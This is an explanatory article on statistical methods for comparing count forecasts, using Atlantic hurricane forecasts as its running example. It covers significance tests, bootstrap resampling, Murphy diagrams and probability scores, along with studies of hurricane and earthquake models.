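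Fissler and colleagues also find that measures based on the correct likelihood tend to be good at detecting differences. For Poisson counts, this is the Poisson deviance, 2[*y* ln(*y*/*f*) + *f* − *y*]. Here it gives almost the same result as squared error, with *t* = −1.36. The measure should be chosen before the test, because trying several and reporting only the most favourable would make the *p*-value meaningless.

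A skilled forecaster can lose to a constant forecast over eleven years. Suppose the expected count is 6 in half of all seasons and 8 in the other half, and a forecaster always forecasts the correct expected count. A constant forecast of 7 would still have the lower RMSE in about 27% of eleven-year records. Fissler and colleagues warn that contests that reward only the winner can therefore encourage dishonest forecasts, because entrants benefit from improving their chance of finishing first rather than their expected score.

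The evidence against persistence is much stronger. Colorado State was closer in nine of the eleven years, and its average error was 2.0 hurricanes smaller. The standard error of that difference is 0.71, so *t* is −2.80 and the *p*-value is 0.02. Leaving out 2020 and 2021, the two worst years for persistence, raises the *p*-value to about 0.05.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists usually compare forecasts with the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995. Like the paired comparison, it divides the average difference in error by its standard error. It can also allow for differences that are correlated over time, which are common when forecasters predict several periods ahead. For example, a forecaster who predicts unemployment a year ahead every quarter may miss the same recession in four successive forecasts, and those four errors contain less information than four unrelated ones.

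The original test compares the result with a normal distribution, which makes chance differences look significant too often in short records. Harvey and colleagues proposed a correction in 1997. For *n* forecasts made *h* periods ahead, they multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compare it with a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty of the standard error. Colorado State learns the result of each August forecast before it makes the next one, so *h* is 1 and the correction is √(10/11). The original statistic of −0.83 becomes −0.79, exactly the result of the paired comparison.

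The correction can't help much if the analyst misjudges how the differences are related. In the hurricane record, successive differences from the constant have a correlation of −0.48, which could easily be chance in so few years. Treating the forecasts as if they looked two years ahead would include this correlation in the standard error and make the standard error much smaller. The corrected statistic would then be −3.9, and the lead over the constant would seem highly significant even though the forecasts were the same.

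In *ForeComp*, a guide to their software for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) describe newer methods that account for the uncertainty in estimating such relationships. One of them gives −1.57 for the hurricane record, but significance requires a value beyond ±3.35. Another would require a value beyond ±12.7 at its default setting, because it would have only one degree of freedom. These methods reduce the risk of false discoveries, but with eleven years of data they could detect only very large differences.

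It can also be hard to tell a real difference from chance in a longer record. Shin and Schor used 40 quarters of data to test whether professional forecasters predicted American economic growth better than a forecast of no change. Three standard versions of the test found a significant difference and four newer versions didn't. They recommend trusting the newer versions when the two kinds disagree.

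In simulations with 75 forecasts made one period ahead, the corrected test gave false alarms 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The rate rose to 11% with forecasts made 12 periods ahead. After an adjustment that gave every test a 5% false alarm rate, each detected a real difference in only about 9% to 13% of the simulations with 75 forecasts made one period ahead. A non-significant result from eleven hurricane seasons is therefore weak evidence that two forecasters are equally good.

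### Resampling whole years

The bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary by resampling the data. The analyst draws eleven years at random from the hurricane record, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some years may appear more than once and others not at all. Each year keeps its forecast, outcome and baseline together, because shuffling them separately would destroy the match between forecasts and outcomes, which is being tested. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

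This interval runs from about −1.9 to +0.7 for the difference in MAE between Colorado State and the constant. Colorado State has the lower MAE in about 77% of the resampled records, the constant in about 19%, and they tie in the rest.

Resampling doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution, but it has other weaknesses with only eleven years of data. The interval is about 16% narrower than the one from the paired comparison, mostly because resampling doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few years. The results also depend heavily on how often 2020 is drawn. It is missing from 35% of the resampled records and appears at least twice in 26%. Resampling also can't produce a season unlike the eleven that occurred.

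Resampling also treats the years as unrelated, which is a problem for persistence because its errors in successive years both depend on one year's count. Drawing blocks of neighbouring years preserves some of this connection, but eleven years contain very few separate blocks.

Resampling is almost useless for the maximum error. Three of the eleven August forecasts missed by three hurricanes, so 97% of the resampled records have a maximum error of 3 and the rest have a smaller one. The resulting interval would make the maximum error look nearly certain, although a longer record would probably contain a larger miss.

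Another method randomly reverses the signs of the yearly differences. It assumes that if the two forecasters are equally good, Colorado State is as likely to win a year by, say, five hurricanes as to lose it by five. The ten years without a tie allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and 548 of them produce a total difference of at least six in either direction. This gives a *p*-value of 0.54, close to the 0.45 from the paired comparison. The method doesn't require a normal distribution or an estimate of the spread.

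### Testing whether the SD ratio differs from 1

An ordinary F test for two variances is the wrong way to check whether the August forecasts' SD ratio of 0.75 differs from 1, because it assumes that the two series are unrelated. The Pitman-Morgan test, devised in 1939, allows for their correlation. It relies on the identity

$$\text{Cov}(f+y,\; f-y) = \text{Var}(f) - \text{Var}(y)$$

where Cov is the covariance, the average product that appears in the numerator of a correlation. If forecasts and outcomes have the same variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. If the forecasts vary less, the correlation is negative. In the hurricane record it is −0.43. With *a* for the SD ratio and *r* for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the test statistic is

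$$t = \frac{(a^2-1)\sqrt{n-2}}{2a\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{(0.559-1)\times 3}{2\times 0.748\times 0.611} \approx -1.45$$

With nine degrees of freedom, *t* would have to be beyond ±2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. The *p*-value is 0.18, so we can't distinguish an SD ratio of 0.75 from 1 with this record. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.17, and the ordinary F test would give a wider one, from 0.39 to 1.44.

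The Pitman-Morgan test assumes that forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, which is doubtful for counts with two extreme seasons. The *t* statistic is −0.66 without 2026 and −2.20 without 2018, but the result is not significant whichever single season is left out.

Squared error is lowest when the standard deviation ratio equals the correlation. To test whether they are equal, fit the line that best predicts outcomes from forecasts and check whether its slope differs from 1. In the hurricane record the slope is 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.67. The estimate is very close to 1, but the forecasts could still have varied more than twice as much as they should have, or considerably too little. Owens and Landsea also found slopes close to 1 for the August forecasts from 1984 to 2001, which makes a serious problem less likely.

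### Leaving out one year at a time

Leaving out each year in turn and recalculating the measures shows which seasons affect them most, and takes only a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the August forecasts, with the omitted year in brackets.

| | All years | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.73 | 1.60 (2018, 2025 or 2026) | 1.90 (2022) |
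| RMSE | 1.98 | 1.84 (2018, 2025 or 2026) | 2.07 (2022) |
| Maximum error | 3 | 3 (any year) | 3 (any year) |
| SD ratio | 0.75 | 0.67 (2024) | 0.85 (2026) |
| Skill on MAE against the constant | 24% | 6% (2020) | 33% (2018) |

MAE and RMSE change by at most 10%, because Colorado State had no miss much larger than the others. The SD ratio changes by up to 13%. Omitting 2024 lowers the ratio because that year's forecast was further above average than the outcome. Omitting 2026 raises it because the outcome was further below average than the forecast.

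The skill score is much less stable than the MAE it is calculated from, and it can depend on a single season even when the forecaster's own errors are steady. Leaving out 2020 lowers the total absolute error from 19 to 17 for Colorado State but from 25 to 18 for the constant forecast, which cuts Colorado State's lead from 6 to 1.

Leaving out old years can't show how much a new year might change the results. If Colorado State missed by seven hurricanes in 2027, as the constant forecast did in 2020, its MAE would rise to 2.17, its RMSE to 2.77 and its maximum error to 7.

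## Deciding when the measures disagree

The forecasts in the hurricane record are mostly easy to rank, because Colorado State's August forecasts have the lowest MAE, RMSE and maximum error. Persistence does better only on the SD ratio. When forecasts are closer in quality, the measures are often more evenly split. A longer record wouldn't always resolve the disagreement, because even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would have to give different forecasts to do best on each measure.

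For major hurricane landfalls, with a Poisson mean of 0.5 a year, the best constant forecast is 0 (the median) for MAE and 0.5 (the mean) for RMSE. The best constant forecast for maximum error over ten years is 1, the midpoint between the lowest count, which will almost certainly be 0, and the highest, which will most likely be 2.

All three forecasts have an SD ratio of 0. A forecaster who can't tell one year from another could reach a ratio of 1 in the long run by drawing random counts from the correct distribution, but this would double the MSE from 0.5 to 1.

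### Averaging the ranks

One compromise is to rank the forecasters on each measure and average the ranks. The table shows the results for six sets of hurricane forecasts, including the August forecasts stretched to an SD ratio of 1 and those of two blind forecasters who alternate between 10 and 4.

| | MAE | RMSE | Maximum error | SD ratio | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast, stretched | 1.77 | 2.08 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
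| August forecast | 1.73 | 1.98 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Constant 7 | 2.27 | 3.26 | 7 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Alternating, 10 first | 3.27 | 3.98 | 9 | 0.93 | 3.88 |
| Persistence | 3.73 | 4.36 | 8 | 0.85 | 4.50 |
| Alternating, 4 first | 4.18 | 4.84 | 10 | 0.93 | 5.13 |

The stretched forecasts win, although they do worse on all three measures of error and, like other inflated forecasts, are of little use for predicting or simulating a season.

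If only the original and stretched forecasts are ranked, the originals win with an average rank of 1.25 against 1.75. Adding persistence and the two alternating forecasters, which nobody would use, reverses that order. Their SD ratios are all closer to 1 than the original forecasts' ratio of 0.75, so the originals fall from second place to fifth on that measure.

Gneiting's simulated market gives a similar result. In it, the statistician knows the true mean and the pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. Gneiting scored the forecasters on squared error, absolute error, error as a share of the outcome and error as a share of the forecast. The pessimist comes second on squared error, first on absolute error and error as a share of the outcome, and third on error as a share of the forecast. The statistician comes first on squared error and second on the rest, so the two tie with an average rank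 of 1.75.

### Choosing one measure from the decision

It is safer to let the use of the forecast determine a single measure:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the forecast, and what a forecast that is too high or too low would cost.
2. Work out which number the decision needs, and ask the forecasters for that number.
3. Before any outcomes arrive, name one measure that is consistent for that number. Fix the baseline and the years at the same time.
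4. Rank the forecasters by that measure, with a paired comparison to show how much of any lead could be chance.
5. Use the other measures to find out why a forecaster did well or badly, without changing the ranking.

| Use of the forecast | Number to ask for | Measure to rank by |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting a total over many years, shops or regions | Mean | Squared error, or the Poisson score for rare counts |
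| A choice where each unit too many costs as much as each unit too few | Median | Absolute error |
| A choice where running short costs more than having some left over | A quantile above the median | Pinball loss |
| Many users whose costs differ or are unknown | A probability for every count | Ranked probability score or logarithmic score |
| Supplying realistic series to another model | Simulated counts | SD ratio, with checks on the average and the distribution |

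A quantile is a number that the outcome has a given chance of not exceeding, so the median is the 50% quantile. Pinball loss is the measure that suits it. For a quantile level *τ*, it is

$$L_\tau(f,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-\tau)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

With *τ* at 0.5, this is half the absolute error. Suppose a relief agency loses three times as much for each hurricane it hasn't prepared for as for each one it prepared for needlessly. The right quantile level is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If the count is Poisson with a mean of 4, the agency should prepare for five hurricanes. If it loses nine times as much, the level is 90% and it should prepare for seven. Ranking the agency's forecasters by MAE would reward them for forecasting four, which is too low in both cases.

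The maximum error isn't in the table because few decisions depend only on the worst year in a record. A planner worried about a bad year usually needs a high quantile instead.

Held and Meyer give different advice for probability forecasts of epidemics, recommending that several scores be evaluated for a more robust comparison. This works well when the scores agree, but if they disagree, someone still has to choose which score to rely on. It is better to make that choice before seeing which forecast each score favours.

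### Using the other measures to find the cause

Once the chosen measure has settled the ranking, disagreements among the other measures help to explain it.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low MAE, SD ratio near 0 | The forecaster reports the median of a rare count, or can't tell the years apart | Check the bias; if users need totals, ask for means and rank by squared error |
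| SD ratio near 1, correlation near 0 | The forecasts copy past counts or contain random noise | Compare the RMSE with a constant's, and use the constant if it is lower |
| SD ratio well above a positive correlation | The forecaster reads too much into weak evidence | Shrink future forecasts towards the average |
| SD ratio well below the correlation | The forecaster is too cautious | Stretch future forecasts away from the average |
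| High correlation, large MAE | The forecasts are biased or on the wrong scale | Correct the bias first, then the scale |
| RMSE far above MAE | A few misses are much larger than the rest | List those years and look for shared conditions |
| Maximum error far above the next-largest | A typing mistake, mismatched years or one extreme season | Check the entry against the original document, and keep it if it is right |
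| One forecaster leads on MAE, another on RMSE | One reports medians and the other means, or one has rare but large misses | Ask which number each reports, then look at the largest errors |

Persistence fits the second pattern in the hurricane record, so the constant 7 is preferable to it.

Shrinking or stretching forecasts relies on the slope of the line that predicts outcomes from forecasts, and eleven years are too few to estimate that slope well. Any correction should also be scored only on new forecasts, since it already uses the outcomes of the old ones.

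### Hurricane models with two different winners

In *Simple Yet Effective*, Colombo, Mattera and Otto (2024) compared five kinds of model that forecast the next year's number of Atlantic hurricanes. They used counts from 1981 to 2022 and tested the models on the last eleven years. Before each test year, they refitted every model to all the earlier years. The models used the same two climate measurements from the previous year, so differences in accuracy came from the models' structure.

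Quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each quantile, including the median, had the lowest MAE. The neural network, an average of 100 trained copies of a time-series design, had the highest directional accuracy, meaning its forecasts moved in the right direction in the largest share of years. Colombo and colleagues then added a third predictor and repeated the comparison.

| | MAE | Directional accuracy | MAE with added predictor | Directional accuracy with added predictor |
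|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 1.96 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 0.8 |
| Count model (INGARCH) | 1.99 | 0.7 | 1.48 | 0.8 |
| Standard time-series model (ARIMA) | 2.15 | 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.8 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 2.26 | 0.8 | 2.10 | 0.8 |
| Boosted trees | 3.25 | 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.7 |

Colombo and colleagues write that quantile regression is also the best model for directional accuracy, but the neural network scored higher in their results. The eleven test years contain ten changes, and the neural network got only one more of them right. This is weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time. The difference in MAE is also weak evidence, since it adds up to only 3.3 hurricanes over the eleven years.

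With the added predictor, quantile regression has the lowest MAE and ties for the best directional accuracy, so the measures no longer conflict. However, Colombo and colleagues designed that predictor after noticing that the models failed in a few unusual years, and two of those years, 2013 and 2020, are in the test period. The improvement therefore comes partly from hindsight, even though the predictor's value for each year uses only earlier data.

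They also scored the models' quantiles with pinball loss, but their evaluation formula has the two weights swapped. Taken literally, it would give a forecaster asked for the 90% quantile a better score for reporting the 10% quantile. The formula they give for fitting the models is correct, so the error may be only in the write-up.

MAE is the more useful of the two measures for anyone planning for next year's hurricanes, because knowing that the count will rise doesn't tell them how much to prepare. Quantile regression had the lowest MAE in both rounds, but its lead over the count model was negligible.

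### Earthquake forecasts and the Poisson score

MAE and directional accuracy test different abilities, so they can rank forecasts differently. Two measures that are both consistent for the mean can also produce different rankings. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, found this with five models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy. Each day from April 2005 to May 2020, every model gave the expected number of these earthquakes for the next seven days in each of 8,993 grid cells. Nearly all the observed counts were zero.

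| Model | Poisson score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

LRWA and SMA are weighted averages of the other three models. LM has the lowest squared error, and LRWA has the lowest Poisson score. These figures differ from those in an earlier paper from 2024 because the team has since corrected how it assigned earthquakes on the edge of a cell.

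For a forecast *f* and an outcome *y*, the Poisson score is

$$S_{\text{Poisson}}(f,y) = f - y\ln f$$

and lower is better. If the true mean is *μ*, the expected score is *f* − *μ* ln *f*. Its slope is 1 − *μ*/*f*, which is zero when *f* equals *μ*. The score is therefore consistent for the mean, and this argument doesn't require the counts to follow a Poisson distribution. The name comes from the Poisson likelihood, which gives the same ranking. So does the Poisson deviance, which is twice this score plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

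Squared error and the Poisson score treat small counts differently. Suppose one cell has a true mean of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.01, and another has a true mean of 10 and a forecast of 10.09. Both forecasts are off by 0.09, so each adds 0.0081 to the expected squared error. But the first error adds about 350 times as much as the second to the expected Poisson score. The Poisson score is infinitely bad if the forecast is zero and even one event occurs, so forecasting zero can't get the best score for rare counts, although it can under MAE.

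Brehmer and colleagues argue that the Poisson score is the more relevant of the two for earthquakes, because people have to make decisions when the expected count is still very small. That is a good reason to choose it, and it is based on those decisions rather than the results. But choosing the Poisson score doesn't establish that LRWA is the better model. A Diebold-Mariano test of the difference in Poisson scores between LRWA and LM gives a *p*-value of 0.12, even with 5,514 days of forecasts.

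LM's forecasts were the highest, so it usually had the worst Poisson score in weeks without an earthquake and often the best in weeks with one. Averaging the scores over all weeks hides this difference.

### Murphy diagrams

Squared error and the Poisson score belong to an infinite family of measures that are consistent for the mean. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, showed how to compare forecasts on the whole family at once. They proved that every such measure is a weighted total of very simple scores, one for each threshold *θ*:

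$$S_\theta(f,y) = \begin{cases} |y-\theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } f \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each simple score corresponds to a decision. Suppose an agency can take a precaution that costs as much as the damage it would prevent in *θ* hurricanes. The agency should act if it expects more than *θ* hurricanes. It makes the right choice when the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of *θ*. When they are on opposite sides, its loss compared with the right choice is proportional to the distance between the outcome and *θ*.

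Squared error weights every threshold equally, while the Poisson score weights each threshold by 1/*θ*, so low thresholds count most. A Murphy diagram plots the average simple score against *θ*, with one curve for each forecaster. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, every measure consistent for the mean ranks that forecaster at least as high. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the measure.

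These are some points on the curves for the hurricane record, as totals over the eleven years:

| Threshold *θ* | August forecast | Constant 7 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 15.0 |
| 12.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

The August forecast's total is no larger than the constant 7's at any threshold, including those between the rows. So no measure consistent for the mean could rank the constant first on this record, though the August forecast's lead may be partly due to luck.

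The August forecast does worse than persistence at thresholds between 5 and 6. An agency with a threshold of 5.5 would have lost 2.5 by following Colorado State in 2018, when the forecast was five hurricanes and eight formed. It would have lost 1.5 by following persistence in 2016, when the forecast was four and seven formed. It would also have lost 0.5 in 2025 with either forecast. A measure that gave nearly all its weight to thresholds between 5 and 6 would rank persistence first, but it would be a strange choice for anyone with no decision in that range.

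In the Italian study, each of the five models has the best score over some range of thresholds. LM does best at high thresholds, and LRWA does well at all of them. Brehmer and colleagues plotted the scores as curves on a logarithmic scale, where the area under each curve equals the model's Poisson score.

More data would not always make such curves stop crossing. If two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one scores better on every consistent measure. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019), a paper on financial risk, lists three reasons why measures can disagree: the forecasters know different things, their models are wrong, or the records are short. Collecting more data removes only the third. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about probability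 forecasts and concludes that the application should determine the score.

### What a full set of probabilities adds

Much of the conflict among the four measures arises because a single number is used for several purposes. A forecaster who gives a probability for every count doesn't have to choose between the mean, the median and a high quantile, because users can calculate whichever they need. The forecaster also doesn't have to change the central estimate from year to year to show that outcomes vary, because the probabilities show how far the count may fall from it.

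Hurricane forecasters already publish ranges and probabilities for their counts. NOAA's *2026 North Atlantic Hurricane Season Outlook Summary* (2026) gives a 70% chance of two to six hurricanes. In August 2025, Klotzbach and colleagues forecast eight hurricanes, with a 68% range of six to ten. They also used a Poisson distribution to plot the chance of exceeding each count.

Two scores are common for such forecasts. Czado, Gneiting and Held discussed both in *Predictive model assessment for count data* in 2009, and Probst and Liboschik, in *scoring*, document software that calculates them. The logarithmic score uses only the probability *p<sub>y</sub>* that the forecaster gave to the count that occurred:

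$$\text{Log score} = -\ln p_y$$

The ranked probability score (RPS) uses the whole distribution. Let *P<sub>k</sub>* be the forecast probability of *k* events or fewer. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(P_k - \mathbf{1}\{y\le k\}\right)^2$$

where the last term is 1 if the outcome was *k* or fewer and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. Both are also proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. For the RPS, this follows from the result for the mean. Each term is a squared error for an outcome of 0 or 1, whose mean is its probability.

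### The 2026 season, scored

Colorado State forecast four hurricanes for 2026 and one formed. If we treat the forecast as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the chance of exactly one hurricane was 7.3%, so the log score is −ln 0.073, or 2.61. The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up the squared errors in the forecast chances of each count or fewer. The chance of no hurricanes was 1.8%, so the first term is almost zero. The chance of one or fewer was 9.2%, and this happened, so the second term is (0.092 − 1)², or 0.825. The terms for two, three and four are 0.580, 0.321 and 0.138, and the later terms add 0.06, for a total of 1.93.

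| Forecast for 2026 | Chance of exactly one | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 4 (Colorado State, August) | 7.3% | 2.61 | 1.93 |
| Poisson, mean 7.2 (long-run average) | 0.54% | 5.23 | 4.70 |
| Poisson, mean 9 (University of Arizona, April) | 0.11% | 6.80 | 6.32 |
| Exactly 4, with certainty | 0% | infinite | 3.00 |

The two universities issued their forecasts four months apart, so the table isn't a fair comparison. The Poisson distribution also makes the University of Arizona's forecast look better than the university's own range would. The university gave a 67% chance of seven to eleven hurricanes, while a Poisson distribution with a mean of 9 gives that range only 60%.

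The forecast in the last row allows only one count, so its RPS equals its absolute error, 3. Spreading the probability over several counts to reflect the uncertainty lowers the RPS to 1.93. The log score in the last row is infinite because the forecast gave the observed count zero probability.

One season isn't enough to tell whether the probabilities were right, but the scores can be averaged over several seasons. With Poisson distributions around each forecast, the average log score for 2016 to 2026 is 2.23 for the August forecasts, 2.68 for the constant 7 and 3.11 for persistence. The August forecasts typically gave the actual count a probability of about 11%, compared with 7% for the constant and 4% for persistence. The August forecasts' lead over the constant comes entirely from 2020 and 2026.

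The RPS also shows how much a forecaster who knows little gains by giving honest probabilities. Suppose again that half of all seasons have an expected count of 4 and the other half 10, with Poisson scatter.

| Forecast | Average RPS in the long run |
|---|---|
| Exactly 7 every year | 3.32 |
| The same long-run probabilities every year | 2.26 |
| Exactly 3 or 11, inflated to an SD ratio of 1 | 2.18 |
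| Exactly 4 or 10, the expected count | 2.03 |
| The correct probabilities for the kind of season | 1.44 |

The forecaster in the second row does not know which kind of season is coming. Publishing the long-run probabilities every year still removes about a third of the error of forecasting 7, even though their average is always 7. The forecaster in the last row knows the same things as the one who forecasts 4 or 10, but reports all of them.

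### Where the probability scores differ

The log score heavily penalizes forecasts that give a very small probability to something that then happens. This is useful if users rely on the odds of rare events, but one season can dominate the average. Held and Meyer also point out that, for forecasts made from simulations, the log score is infinite if the actual count never appeared among the simulated ones. The RPS is less sensitive to extremes and rewards forecasts for putting probability on counts close to the actual one.

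Either score can disagree with RMSE. Held and Meyer tested forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead, over four seasons. A time-series model for counts had the lowest RMSE, at 5,558 cases compared with 6,527 for a simple forecast based on the same calendar weeks in past years. But the simple forecast had the better log score (8.86 against 9.12), because the count model's forecast distributions were much too wide, even though its central estimates were closer. The count model could still be the better choice for a health service that needs only an expected number of patients, but not for one that needs the odds of running out of beds.

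Some forecasters now choose a score for each purpose. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) judges whole distributions with the log score and the RPS (under its more general name, the continuous ranked probability score). For planning reception capacity, it adds the pinball loss at the 95% quantile and an average of pinball losses over a range of high quantiles. These losses penalize forecasts that are too low much more than forecasts that are too high, which suits an agency that could run out of places if it relied on a low forecast.

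### When one number is the right thing to ask for

Many people who use forecasts need a single number. A shop has to order a particular quantity, and a budget needs one figure for emergency supplies. Ehm and colleagues also give reporting requirements, tradition and ease of communication as reasons. Jacksonville Today's *Forecasters expect least active hurricane season in more than a decade* (2026) gave Colorado State's August forecast to readers in Florida as nine named storms, four hurricanes and one major hurricane, and few of those readers would have used a table of probabilities.

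Means are also easier to combine than probability distributions. Brehmer and colleagues can get the expected number of earthquakes for all of Italy by adding the expected numbers for the 8,993 cells. The cells' separate probability distributions aren't enough to work out the distribution of the total, because they don't include how much an earthquake in one cell raises the chance of others nearby.

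Probabilities are also less useful when the record is short. Eleven seasons are barely enough to tell whether the August forecasts beat a constant, and too few to check whether a stated 5% chance was really 5%. A forecaster with one client whose costs are known may do better to supply the quantile those costs imply and be judged by pinball loss.

A forecaster with many different users should publish the probabilities and put one number at the top, with a label. "Four hurricanes, the average of what we expect" and "four hurricanes, as likely to be too high as too low" are different claims, and anyone who checks the forecast later will need to know which one the forecaster made.
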